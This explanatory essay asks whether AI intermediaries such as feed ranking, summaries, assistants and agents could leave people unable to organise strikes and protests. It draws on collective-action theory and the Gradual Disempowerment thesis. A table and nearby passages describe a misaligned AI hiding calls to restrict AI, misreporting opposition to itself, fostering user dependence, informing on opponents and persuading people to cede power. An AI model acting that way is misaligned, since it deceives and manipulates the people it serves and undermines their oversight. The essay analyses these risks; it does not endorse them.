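# AI intermediaries and the human capacity for collective action

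## What do people need from their communications in order to act together?

Collective action, such as a strike, boycott or mass protest, is action that many people take together for an end that none of them could reach alone. It depends on communication, because people have to find one another and learn what others intend before they can act together. Until recently they did this face to face, or through leaflets, newspapers, telephones and broadcasts. A growing part of this communication now goes through AI intermediaries, meaning AI systems that select, summarise, rewrite, answer or block what passes between people. Some writers on AI risk fear that such systems could leave a population unable to organise at all. Whether the fear is reasonable depends on what organising requires, which social scientists have debated since the 1960s.

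### Free riding and coordination

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) disputed the assumption, then common in the social sciences, that people with a common interest will act to further it. Suppose every worker in an industry would gain from higher wages. If a union wins them, a worker who paid no dues gets the raise too, and his dues alone would hardly have changed the result. A rational and self-interested worker therefore keeps his money, which is called free riding. Olson concluded that large groups will not act in their common interest unless something compels their members or rewards them separately. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that this claim soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

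Much of the argument depends on group size. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson explained that a person who acts alone for a group of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit, while in a group of a million he gets a millionth. Large groups that do organise have usually found what he called selective incentives, which reward or punish people according to whether they did their share. His clearest examples are the picket line and the closed shop, a rule that makes union membership a condition of the job.

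*Rational Ritual*, by the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001), addresses a different obstacle, the coordination problem, in which each person wants to take part if enough others do. His main political example is protest against a government, where a larger crowd is more likely to succeed and each person in it is less likely to be arrested.

A strike can pose either problem. In an invented example, a worker is employed at a large factory, where one striker more or less does not decide the outcome. If the strike succeeds, every worker gets a raise worth 3, whether or not they struck. Each striker loses 1 in pay either way. If the strike fails, the employer punishes the strikers, and each loses another 2.

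| What the worker does | Too few others strike | Enough others strike |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | −3 | 2 |
| Stays at work, and nobody minds | 0 | 3 |
| Stays at work, and strikers shun him (a cost of 2) | 0 | 1 |

If nobody minds a worker staying at work during a strike, doing so is worth more to him in both columns. He is then a free rider, and no news about his colleagues' plans will persuade him to strike. If strikers shun those who stay at work, he does better to work through a small strike and join a large one, so his choice depends on whether he expects enough others to strike. Let *p* be the probability he assigns to that. On average, striking is worth 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is 5*p* − 3, and staying at work is worth *p*, so he strikes once *p* is above three-quarters. By the same calculation, the free rider would strike only if *p* were above 1.5, which is impossible for a probability.

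Two outcomes can then sustain themselves. Everyone works because they expect the others to work, or everyone strikes because they expect the others to strike. The factory can move from one outcome to the other when the workers' expectations change, even if what they want stays the same.

Chwe points out, however, that people usually want to join in punishing free riders only if others do too, so Olson's remedy of shunning is itself a coordination problem. Strikers also need to know who stayed at work. Communications therefore matter to both free riding and coordination, but most directly to coordination, because a better channel can raise *p* but cannot by itself make a free rider want to take part.

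Scholars disagree about whether free riding or coordination is the bigger obstacle in practice. Olson could point to consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed, which are large groups with obvious common interests but very little organisation. Chwe cites others who think coordination describes political protest better. The risk of arrest is a good reason to agree with them about protest, because it falls as the crowd grows. Most strikes probably involve both problems.

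People also have different thresholds, meaning the share of others they must see taking part before they join. Chwe describes a protest with militants, who have low thresholds and turn out even if only a few others do; moderates, who have high thresholds and wait until taking part looks reasonable; and hangers-on, who come for the crowd and are indifferent to the cause.

People's words and actions can mislead others about what they want. A worker's private preference is what he would choose in a secret ballot, and his public preference is what he says or shows he wants when others can see. If he wants a strike but tells the foreman he is content, he is doing what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Kuran used the idea to explain why governments that look secure sometimes fall suddenly. Colleagues can count only public preferences, and their estimates of what others want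 can be far off. In a 1972 American survey that Chwe cites, 15% of white respondents favoured racial segregation, while 72% believed that most white people in their area did. Poor communication is only one possible cause of such errors. Chwe notes that most researchers have attributed them to individual psychology, such as a tendency to assume that most people share one's own view.

### Why a public announcement does more than a private message

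Suppose a union texts 500 workers individually to call a strike for Monday at eight. Every worker now knows the plan, but one who will strike only if many others do still hesitates, because he cannot tell whether the others received the message. If he learns that they did, he may wonder whether they know that he received it too, and therefore expect him to strike. The doubt disappears only when the plan is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The philosopher David Lewis and the sociologist Morris Friedell defined the term in 1969, as Chwe recounts in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?* (2015).

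When an email invitation has an open list of recipients, everyone sees who else received it. With blind copies, each person gets the same words but doesn't learn who else got them. Chwe finds the same difference in a political campaign. During the 1996 Republican primary, a firm working for Bob Dole telephoned more than ten thousand Iowa voters to attack a rival's tax plan, and a spokesman defended the calls by saying they mirrored Dole's television advertisements. But people watching a television advertisement know that others are watching it too, while people who get a phone call have little idea whether anyone else got one.

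Governments have made use of people's uncertainty about what others know. Egypt held the price of a loaf of bread constant for nearly thirty years, and when Anwar Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, major riots followed. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Each household could notice that its own loaf had changed, but it could not be sure how many others had noticed, as it could with a price rise.

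These cases are illustrations, and other explanations could fit them. An experiment in San Bartolomé Quialana, a rural community in the Mexican state of Oaxaca, comes closer to a test. Eric Arias measured the effect of an audio soap opera meant to reduce violence against women. Chwe reports that people who heard it at home on a CD player showed no significant change in attitude, but attitudes did change when the same programme was played over the village loudspeaker or in community meetings. Meetings also let people talk, which may account for part of the effect, and the experiment measured attitudes in one village rather than collective action such as a strike.

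Strict common knowledge requires an endless chain of "he knows that I know", which nobody reasons through. According to *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015), ordinary human coordination never reaches this ideal, and people rely on rules of thumb, such as gathering the group and having each member declare himself in front of the rest. Chwe observes that two people can get the same result by catching each other's eye. In practice, then, common knowledge comes in degrees, and some channels supply much more of it than others.

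### What a channel must supply

To organise through any channel, people must be able to find others who want the same thing, learn how many of them there are, agree on a time and place, and trust that the messages are real.

Finding one another is hardest for people who do not already meet. Olson quotes Adam Smith's eighteenth-century observation that townspeople "can easily combine together", while country people live too far apart to do so. The unemployed have the same trouble today because they have no workplace where they can gather. So do people assaulted by the same man, since each may believe she is the only one. Chwe describes Callisto, a web-based reporting system that a nonprofit was developing in 2015. A survivor could upload evidence, and the system would forward it to the authorities once another person uploaded evidence about the same attacker. A software intermediary can evidently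 help people find each other, and this design does so without requiring any survivor to come forward alone.

When people will join in only if enough others do, the pattern of friendships affects whether they act together. News travels faster through loose acquaintances than through tight circles, yet empirical studies often find that tight circles are better at acting together. Chwe explains this with common knowledge. In a tight circle your friends know one another, so you are more likely to know what they know. A channel that carries news to many separate people may still leave each of them unsure what the others know.

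People who agree on a goal still have to choose a date, and they may disagree about how to coordinate. An existing gathering can settle the time and place without anyone sending a message. The anthropologist Abner Cohen, whom Chwe quotes, described Friday midday prayer in Islam as both a display of loyalty to the political order and an ideal occasion for rebellion, because it brings the men of the community together in one place at a known hour.

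People also need to trust that a message comes from the people it claims to come from. A worker who suspects that a strike call or the names under it are forged learns nothing from it about his colleagues. The callers in Iowa introduced themselves as "Iowa Farm Families", but they worked for a firm under contract to Dole.

### The AI systems that now stand between people

AI intermediaries do at least seven kinds of work: they rank feeds, moderate posts, summarise messages and news, draft messages, answer questions that people might otherwise have asked each other, keep people company, and act as their agents. One product often does several of these.

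Ranking reaches by far the most people. A ranking system chooses which posts appear in a user's feed and in what order. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, counted an average of 3.64 billion daily users in September 2026. Some of them only exchange private messages, so fewer people read a ranked feed. *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, credits the company's AI investments with better recommendations and more interaction by users. Moderation systems on the same platforms check posts against the rules and hide or remove some of them, but the number of users doesn't show how many posts these systems take down.

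Feeds have also become a main route to news. The *Digital News Report* (2026), from the Reuters Institute, Oxford's journalism research centre, draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. According to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026), 54% of respondents got news from social media and video networks, and 51% from news organisations' own sites and apps.

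AI summaries of news have a much smaller audience so far. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), from the Reuters Institute, found that 10% of respondents used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% called them their main source. Among people who used chatbots for news, 34% asked for summaries and 42% asked follow-up questions. Across 27 markets, only 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original story, compared with 19% from search engines. That gap is smaller than it looks because only 9% of people in those markets used chatbots for news at all, and nearly half of those users said they clicked through regularly. The figures leave out people who see a summary without asking for one. By March 2026, Google had brought AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries in its search results, to every surveyed market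 except France, though it disables them for some kinds of breaking news.

The numbers are far larger for questions in general. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI also claims that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five on Google. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) notes that the company did not explain the comparison, and that an outside estimate from mid-2025 data put the share at about 12%. By either estimate, people now ask a machine a great many questions, including some they might once have asked a colleague or a neighbour.

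The use of AI for drafting and companionship is harder to count. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, told a journalist that people first used it mostly for help with writing and coding, but OpenAI's total does not show how many drafts become messages to another person or how many users want a companion. ChatGPT's voice features have 250 million weekly users, a figure that covers dictation as well as conversation.

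Agents are the newest kind of AI intermediary, and they go furthest into private correspondence. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced agents called dots, which run continuously, watch a user's connected email and calendar, and act without waiting for a prompt, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). In December the company extended them to its $20-a-month plan. More than 100 million people pay for some version of ChatGPT, so at most that many have access to dots, and fewer may use them. Meta's rival agent, Muse, launched in August and had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by October, Veiga (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*.

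OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026) lists rearranging the shifts at a volunteer event the user is organising, a small piece of collective action, among the everyday uses of dots. Dots can already draft emails, and dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that they will soon have their own email addresses and read messages that users forward to them. When an organiser and a volunteer both use such agents, one agent may write the message asking people to turn out, and another may read it before the volunteer does.

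## Why might AI intermediaries leave people unable to organise?

An AI assistant that reads a volunteer's messages before he does can leave one out, shorten it or answer it for him. Some writers worry that small interventions like these, repeated across a society, could lead to atomisation, in which people lack the ties and mutual knowledge they need to act as a group. The paper that comes closest to making this argument covers it in part of one sentence, so parts of the argument have to be reconstructed.

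### The claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI. In their view, institutions have served people fairly well because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, roles that AI could fill. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. The state would also gain new influence over culture and behaviour, which "might make coordination amongst humans more difficult" and so weaken resistance.

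Kulveit and colleagues imagine people reaching culture mainly through AI intermediaries that "curate, interpret, and personalize" it, with AI companions as coworkers, advisers, partners and therapists. They expect opting out to become difficult, and perhaps impossible for parts of culture that people can only reach with an AI's help, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. They call this outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself", but object that people could no longer steer their culture. They don't discuss how it would affect strikes or protests.

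They come closer to the subject when they discuss the state. Protest and the threat of revolution have long been a last check on governments. A state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it puts any pressure on the government. They cite Steven Feldstein's 2021 book on digital repression for this point. When they later describe a possible future state, they drop the "might" and write that AI policing "eliminates the possibility of meaningful protest or revolution". They offer no further evidence for the stronger claim.

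Kulveit and colleagues also expect unions to lose leverage once employers can replace workers with AI. This is a separate problem from being unable to organise, because a union could get every member to strike and still lose.

The blogger Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, reads the paper as saying that it "will become impossible for humans to coordinate and collude against the AIs". This is much stronger than the paper's claim about coordination. He is also thinking of a different task, getting rival countries and companies to stop handing decisions to AI, which would be far harder to arrange than a strike at one factory.

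David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, is less certain than Zvi. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said that AI systems which serve their users well would also help people see what is happening and coordinate. He thought it was unclear whether this help would outweigh the harmful pressures in the long run. He later said he expected the ability to coordinate to rise while human influence falls, and wondered whether people will still matter by the time coordination gets easier.

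### The argument in four premises

A version strong enough to reach a lasting loss of collective action needs more than Kulveit and colleagues supply. It can be put like this:

1. Most of the communication that people could use to organise passes through AI systems.
2. Those systems alter what people learn about one another, including what others want and what they will do.
3. The alteration reduces organising on balance, after allowing for any help the same systems give.
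4. Nothing restores the ability to organise before its loss becomes permanent.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, the chance that all four were true would be only about 24%.

The first premise holds only if the channels without AI intermediaries are too few, too slow or too dangerous to use. The volume of AI-mediated communication is a poor guide to whether this is true. Ranking systems already reach billions of people, but workers who can talk at the factory gate can plan a strike there even if an assistant handles 95% of their messages.

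Any summary or ranking alters what people learn about one another to some extent, so AI systems do too. It is much harder to say whether they reduce organising on balance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends judging AI's effect on information by what happens to coordination, and warns against treating the amount of synthetic content as a sufficient measure of harm. For example, people in a country full of machine-written posts could still organise well.

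AI intermediaries could also help dissidents considerably. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) considers networks in which a central hub uses AI to help members word messages and then releases thousands of them at once, giving isolated dissidents the safety of a crowd. AI tuned on the censors' own guidelines could also help them signal opposition without triggering a takedown or an arrest. The paper adds that all this depends on who governs the hub. Whoever runs it could stop the release or hand over the list of members.

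Kulveit and colleagues argue that a general loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, but they do not argue separately that this holds for the ability to organise. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including theirs, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. An interruption such as a war, an economic crash or a long network failure could push people back onto channels that no AI controls.

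### Five routes to the loss

AI intermediaries could reduce organising in at least five ways, which interfere with different things people need in order to organise. The invented factory from earlier helps to tell them apart. A worker there joins a strike only if he thinks there is at least a 75% chance that enough others will.

The most direct way to stop people organising is to filter out calls to act. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that information threatens authoritarian rulers mainly when it creates shared expectations that make collective action possible. A government can therefore tolerate much criticism and remove the posts that name a time and place. Partial blocking can be enough, because extra effort or delay deters many people who could get round it. Similarly, an AI assistant might let workers complain freely about their wages but refuse to help them draft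 a strike call.

AI can also distort what people believe about others. Fake accounts can make a government look popular, and a summary can turn forty angry replies into "some colleagues have concerns". Even accurate summaries don't create common knowledge when people receive them privately. If each worker's assistant tells him that 80% of his colleagues want to strike, he still doesn't know whether they have been told the same, and the wording may differ for each reader.

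AI can also weaken collective action more slowly, by replacing the ties between people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI can supply unlimited affection and patience, which other people cannot. In the factory, a worker joins a large strike partly because his colleagues would shun him if he stayed at work. If *s* is how bad being shunned would be for him, he strikes when he thinks the chance that enough others will strike is above 3/(2 + *s*). When *s* is 2, this threshold is the 75% given above. If an AI companion at home makes the shunning easier to bear and *s* falls to 1.5, the threshold rises to about 86%. Once *s* is 1 or less, he never strikes, however many colleagues do, because he would rather free-ride on their strike. But AI can also strengthen ties, as the title of *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) indicates.

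Exposing organisers can prevent collective action because they can then be arrested or dismissed, and because others become afraid to take part. An AI system that reads a company's chat messages could identify the militants who would start a strike, and the employer could dismiss them before others could join them. Harsher punishment also deters the workers who remain. If the extra loss for taking part in a failed strike rises from 2 to 4, a worker needs to be about 83% sure that enough others will join, up from 75%.

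Finally, AI could change what people want. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI could test huge numbers of cultural products and find those that best exploit psychological weaknesses. People absorbed in them might stop caring about wages or elections. This may not count as losing the ability to organise, since people who don't want to strike may still be able to. But it would probably last longer than the other losses. A worker who cannot reach his colleagues, or misjudges them, is still discontented and may act if the obstacle disappears, whereas one who has stopped caring has no reason to.

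### Who would be responsible?

A government, a company or a misaligned AI (one that pursues aims its user and developer do not share) could use these routes. Most of the routes could also arise without anyone intending it.

| Route | Government | Company | Misaligned AI | Nobody in particular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering calls to act | Orders providers to block them | Bans them to avoid trouble with the authorities | Hides calls to restrict AI | Users ask for fewer upsetting messages |
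| Distorting beliefs about others | Fakes public support | Ranks posts for attention, whatever picture results | Misreports how many people oppose it | Summaries leave out awkward or minority views |
| Replacing human ties | Promotes companions as a calming influence | Sells companions | Makes users depend on it | People find AI company easier |
| Exposing organisers | Searches private messages | Monitors its own staff | Informs on its opponents | Unlikely, since someone must use the information |
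| Changing what people want | Spreads propaganda through chatbots | Designs products to hold attention | Persuades people to hand over power | Tastes drift as AI produces more of the culture |

Governments may have the strongest motive to weaken people's ability to organise. Duvenaud expects that people without jobs would have more time for politics and more need of it. If they lived on a basic income from the state, activism would be their main way to increase it. A government under this constant pressure would have reason to weaken its citizens politically. Duvenaud's prediction that activism would rise at first also counts against the idea that people will simply drift apart.

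Competition is a check on filtering by companies, though perhaps not by governments. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Zvi quotes, thinks "checks and balances forever" is the more likely future because AIs in different countries are unlikely to collude. By the same reasoning, a company that hid strike calls could lose customers to a rival that showed them. Zvi replies that the paper never relied on collusion. Competition gives little protection if users like the filters, since every company will then offer them.

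Kulveit and colleagues put most weight on cases like this, where nobody plans the outcome. They write that society can drift away from human interests without any deliberate scheme by AI systems, as each system follows the goals it was given. A loss that nobody planned is harder to fight in one respect, because people have no ruler to overthrow or company to boycott, but it may be easier to escape. Secret police adapt when dissidents change their methods, but if a filter exists only because users like calm evenings, nobody will adjust it to stop workers who start meeting in a café.

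### Why obedient assistants may not be enough

Much AI safety research aims at intent alignment, getting an AI system to try to do what its user or developer wants. Success would mostly remove the dangers in the table's column for misaligned AI, but it might do little about the table's other dangers.

In a hypothetical factory, each of the 500 workers has asked his AI assistant to spare him upsetting messages in the evening. On Sunday night an organiser writes to all of them to call a strike for Monday at eight. Her message mentions lost pay and possible punishment, so every assistant holds it back until morning, as its user asked. By the time the workers read it, they are already at their machines. The organiser has had no replies and assumes that her colleagues are content.

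A worker could turn off his own filter before the next call. He would then see the message, but he would still go to work because he would have no reason to think his colleagues had seen it. Changing the setting helps him only if many others change theirs, and the workers would have to agree on that through the same assistants, so they would still have a coordination problem even though each worker's AI serves him.

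An obvious objection is that the assistant follows its instructions too literally. Most workers would want to hear about a strike at their own factory, whatever they had said about upsetting messages, and an assistant with better judgement would show them the call or at least ask. The example also assumes that the workers don't talk to each other on the way in. It shows that intent alignment does not guarantee that people can organise, but not how often this sort of failure would happen.

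An assistant with better judgement could still refuse its user's requests because it is aligned with its developer, or with a government that regulates the developer. Duvenaud doubts that a government would let AI systems organise a really effective protest against it. He thinks governments might keep fully obedient systems for themselves and leave everyone else with "hobbled civilian versions".

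### Would power pass to a few people instead?

A reader commenting on the paper's forum post objected that the dynamics it describes are more likely to concentrate power in a few people than to disempower humanity as a whole. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the same objection at greater length. It argues that if AI did all the work, the income would go to the humans who owned the capital. The leading states and AI companies are run by perhaps dozens of people, who could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. The essay guesses, in what it calls rough thinking, that if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

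Duvenaud's best answer is that the owners of a machine economy they did not understand could go the way of English monarchs, who once had absolute power and became figureheads with little freedom to act. But he thinks the most likely course is a gradual weakening followed by a coup or some other fast seizure of power, which is close to what his critics expect.

The disagreement matters less for most people's ability to organise than it first appears. Factory workers who cannot reach one another gain nothing if a few owners can. A small ruling group would also have good reason to keep everyone else apart. In Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of her views on concentrated power, Rose Hadshar expects that people who have lost their economic importance will resist less effectively, that disrupted information will keep them from noticing what is happening, and that together these will make it easier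 for someone to seize power. Hadshar also concedes that almost everyone would lose from such an outcome, including some of today's elites. They would therefore share an interest in preventing it, but they could act together only if they could find one another.

The essay's other main objection is that gradual problems give people time to understand them and respond, with AI's help. This objection is more damaging to the claim that the loss would be permanent, and it is a good reason to doubt predictions of many slow-moving disasters. It is weaker here, because a public response requires the ability that people would be losing. The loss would also be hard to detect, since a country without protests looks much the same whether its people are content, afraid to speak, or unable to find out how many others agree with them.

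## Why do governments that look secure sometimes fall within weeks?

Mass demonstrations were unheard of in East Germany between 1953 and 1989, as the political scientist Susanne Lohmann recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997). On 25 September 1989, people in Leipzig held the first of a series of Monday marches. The Berlin Wall fell about six weeks later, and East Germany ceased to exist in October 1990.

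*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains sudden collapses by preference falsification. People who come to dislike their government hide it for as long as the opposition looks weak. Because few people protest, everyone underestimates the opposition, including those who are hiding their own views. Then some minor event prompts a few of them to protest, which makes it safer for others to follow. If this is right, a population can be silent for decades and still be able to act together. That would weaken the case that AI intermediaries could permanently destroy that ability, but the theory rests on assumptions that later research has challenged.

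### Thresholds and cascades

Kuran built on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Granovetter used riots as his main example but thought thresholds applied equally to strikes. Being one of only a few strikers is risky, so he expected untenured teachers, who have less job security, to have higher thresholds than tenured ones.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot alone, another will riot if one person already has, a third needs to see two rioters, and so on up to a person who needs to see 99. The first breaks a window, the next joins him, and the riot grows until it includes all 100. If the person who needed to see one rioter is replaced by somebody who needs to see two, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody will join him, so the riot ends there. A newspaper would probably report a mob of radicals in the first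 case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds differ by one person.

In general, let *r*(*t*) be the share of people taking part at time *t*, and let *F*(*r*) be the share whose thresholds are *r* or lower. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]. If 60% are rioting now, the share rioting next will be the share with thresholds of 60% or less. The process stops when the share taking part equals the share with thresholds at or below it.

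Kuran later used a society of ten people, small enough to follow person by person. The thresholds below are percentages of the whole society.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| After one change | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

With the original thresholds, person 1 protests alone and turnout stays at 10%, because everyone else needs to see at least 20%. Suppose person 2 then has a bad encounter with the police, and her threshold drops to 10%. She joins person 1, and turnout of 20% is enough for person 3. His arrival makes it 30%, which brings out person 4, and so on through person 9. Person 10 never joins, so turnout ends at 90%.

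The average threshold has fallen by one point, from 47% to 46%. It could have fallen much further without adding a protester. If persons 2 to 9 all had thresholds of 20%, the average would be 26% and the society would be far readier to rebel, but person 1 would still be protesting alone. An observer counting protesters could not tell this society from the original one.

A mistake can also start the cascade. If person 2 keeps her threshold of 20% but wrongly believes that two people are already protesting, she joins the protest, and turnout really does reach 20%.

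### Where the thresholds come from

Granovetter took people's preferences as given. Kuran derives their thresholds from a choice between publicly supporting the government and publicly supporting the opposition. He represents a person's private preference by a number *x*, which is 0 for somebody who fully agrees with the government and 1 for somebody who fully agrees with the opposition. *S* is the share of the population that this person expects to side with the opposition in public. The two choices are worth:

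- Supporting the government: *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)
- Supporting the opposition: *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*)

The functions *f* and *F* measure reputation, meaning the rewards and punishments people receive for their known political stand. A government supporter may keep his job and stay out of prison, while an opposition supporter may gain friends and a sense of importance. Each side's rewards grow with its size, so *f* depends on the government's share, 1 − *S*, and *F* on the opposition's share, *S*.

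*N* measures integrity, the satisfaction a person gets from showing what they really want. It is larger when their public position is closer to their private one. Someone whose private position *x* is 0.8 gets *N*(0.8) from siding with the opposition but only *N*(0.2) from siding with the government.

He chooses the opposition when it is worth more to him. Rearranging the terms, this happens when

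*N*(*x*) − *N*(1 − *x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) − *F*(*S*).

The left side is what he gains in integrity by switching to the opposition, and it rises with his dislike of the government. The right side is what he loses in reputation, and it shrinks as the opposition grows. His threshold is the value of *S* at which the two sides are equal. People with a higher *x* have lower thresholds, so those who dislike the government most switch first.

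For example, suppose *f* is 1 + 2(1 − *S*), *F* is 1 + 2*S*, and *N* doubles its input. The condition then reduces to *S* > 1 − *x*, so a person with an *x* of 0.8 switches once he expects more than 20% of the population to oppose the government. If the government raises the reward for loyalty by 1, the condition becomes *S* > 1.25 − *x*, and his threshold rises to 45%. Even a person with an *x* of 1 now has a threshold of 25%, so nobody is willing to go first, although nobody's private preferences have changed.

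Kuran leaves the benefit of living under a better government out of these sums because one person's choice has almost no effect on who governs, which was also Olson's starting point. People in the model protest for the sake of conscience, company and safety, so they have no reason to free-ride. The economist Gordon Tullock had already explained revolutions by personal gains and losses, but he didn't count integrity among them. Including it helps explain why the Shah of Iran's supporters deserted him at different times, and why some held out at great risk even after he fell.

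The model also gives some people more weight than others. A lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region, so a small but influential group can carry out a revolution. The assumptions that everyone faces the same rewards and has the same estimate of *S* are harder to accept. Kuran also says little about how ordinary people form that estimate, which matters a great deal if somebody controls what they see of one another.

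### What it takes to start a revolution

Kuran works through several imaginary countries, including the four below. Nobody in any of them openly opposes the government.

| Expected opposition needed to start a revolution | Open opposition afterwards | Revolutionary potential |
|---|---|---|
| No level is enough | 0% | 0 |
| More than 50% | 80% | 0.3 |
| More than 20% | 100% | 0.8 |
| More than 15% | 100% | 0.85 |

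He calculates revolutionary potential by taking the shift in opinion that a revolution would bring, subtracting the jump in expectations needed to start it, and dividing by the largest shift possible. In the second country this is 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3. In the country at the top of the table, even if everybody expected 70% of the population to oppose the government, only 20% would oppose it, and expectations would fall back to zero. In the country at the bottom, a fifth of the population fully agrees with the opposition but keeps quiet.

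In this model, growing dislike of the government can make a country ready for revolution but cannot start one by itself, because even the angriest people may be unwilling to go first. A change in rewards, such as a weaker police force, can do both. A sudden rise in the expected size of the opposition can start a revolution only if the country is ready for one.

Some historical evidence supports the claim about discontent. Kuran cites David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between hardship and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. Their data are more useful than a list of revolutions because they include quiet years as well as violent ones.

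The model also implies that opposition leaders should try to raise *S*. In Iran, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini organised strikes and demonstrations to create the impression that nearly everyone opposed the Shah. He also tried to stop his followers from shooting at soldiers, because he wanted the army to change sides and knew how important its support was.

### Surprise in 1789, 1917 and 1979

The theory is meant to explain why revolutions surprise people who had every reason to expect them. For France, Kuran relies on the historian Alexis de Tocqueville, who found that Louis XVI saw the middle class as his strongest supporters just before they became the main force behind the revolt. Kuran adds that Frederick the Great of Prussia also failed to foresee the trouble in France, but this proves little because Frederick died in 1786, three years before the revolution began.

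The Russian evidence is better. Kuran reports that Lenin, speaking in Switzerland in early 1917, expected his own generation to die before the revolution came. Three days before the monarchy fell, the British ambassador reported, "Some disorders occurred to-day, but nothing serious". The Empress Alexandra blamed the disorder on hooligans, who she thought would probably have stayed home if the weather had been very cold.

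In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study found his position very secure. In May 1978 his wife had to ask who Khomeini was. That spring, Khomeini was telling close associates that the Shah would survive. As late as December 1978, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

This shows that people were surprised, but not that preference falsification was the reason. A ruler's blunder or an army's sudden disloyalty would also surprise people, even if nobody had been hiding their views. Kuran therefore needs evidence that people hid their views, and he has some for Iran. When the Shah founded a new party four years before the revolution, most politically important Iranians rushed to join it, and many later said they had resented having to. Several clerics who became prominent after the revolution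 had worked for organisations linked to the Shah's government.

But people gave these accounts afterwards, when anyone who had served the Shah had good reason to say he had done so unwillingly. Kuran admits this in a note. Tocqueville saw the French rewriting their pasts in the same way, so he worked almost entirely from documents written before 1789.

The triggers of the revolutions fit the theory fairly well. The French and Iranian governments had both relaxed their repression, which lowers thresholds in the model. The Shah gave the press more freedom and opened some military trials to the public, partly to act before US President Jimmy Carter could press him on human rights. A theory in which people revolt because their treatment is getting worse does not easily explain why revolt followed these popular measures.

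Chance played a larger part in Russia. On 23 February 1917, by the calendar Russia then used, people queuing for food in Petrograd shared the streets with 20,000 locked-out workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers and women marching for Women's Day. Few of them had come out to start a revolution, but once they were in the street they could see how many they were. Most of the soldiers guarding the capital were new recruits, and their regiments disintegrated when they met the crowds. The dynasty fell within four days.

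Kuran also uses the theory to explain why revolutionary governments often turn on their own supporters. People who joined only when it became safe may desert just as quickly, and the new rulers have recently seen how fast people can desert a government. In Iran, the Islamic government imprisoned or executed thousands of people who had risked their lives demonstrating against the Shah. This is harder to explain with theories in which people revolt because they want the new order.

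### Leipzig in the autumn of 1989

Kuran applied the theory to the end of communism in *The East European Revolution of 1989* (1991), and at book length in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). The most detailed numbers come from Leipzig. People marched there on thirteen consecutive Mondays, from 25 September to 18 December, and Lohmann puts the peak at more than 300,000 on 6 November, three days before the Wall fell. East Berlin had the largest single demonstration, on 4 November, but Leipzig had the highest turnout over the whole autumn, both in total and relative to its population.

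People already gathered on Mondays for prayers at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig, so protesters knew when and where to come without a secret network. Karl-Dieter Opp, a German sociologist, and his colleagues treat Leipzig as a perfect case of a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. West German television, which most East Germans could receive, carried news of the marches to people who had not been there. The local newspaper was slower to give them prominence. Lohmann's notes cite its coverage on page 10 the day after the first march and on the front page on 17 October, the day after a later march.

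*The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann 1994) covers 42 Monday demonstrations over five cycles of protest between 1989 and 1991. In Kuran's model, a bigger crowd attracts people because it makes joining safer and more rewarding. Lohmann argues instead that the public can learn about the government from the turnout. Marching takes effort and carries risk, so a person who marches gives credible evidence of how bad he thinks things are.

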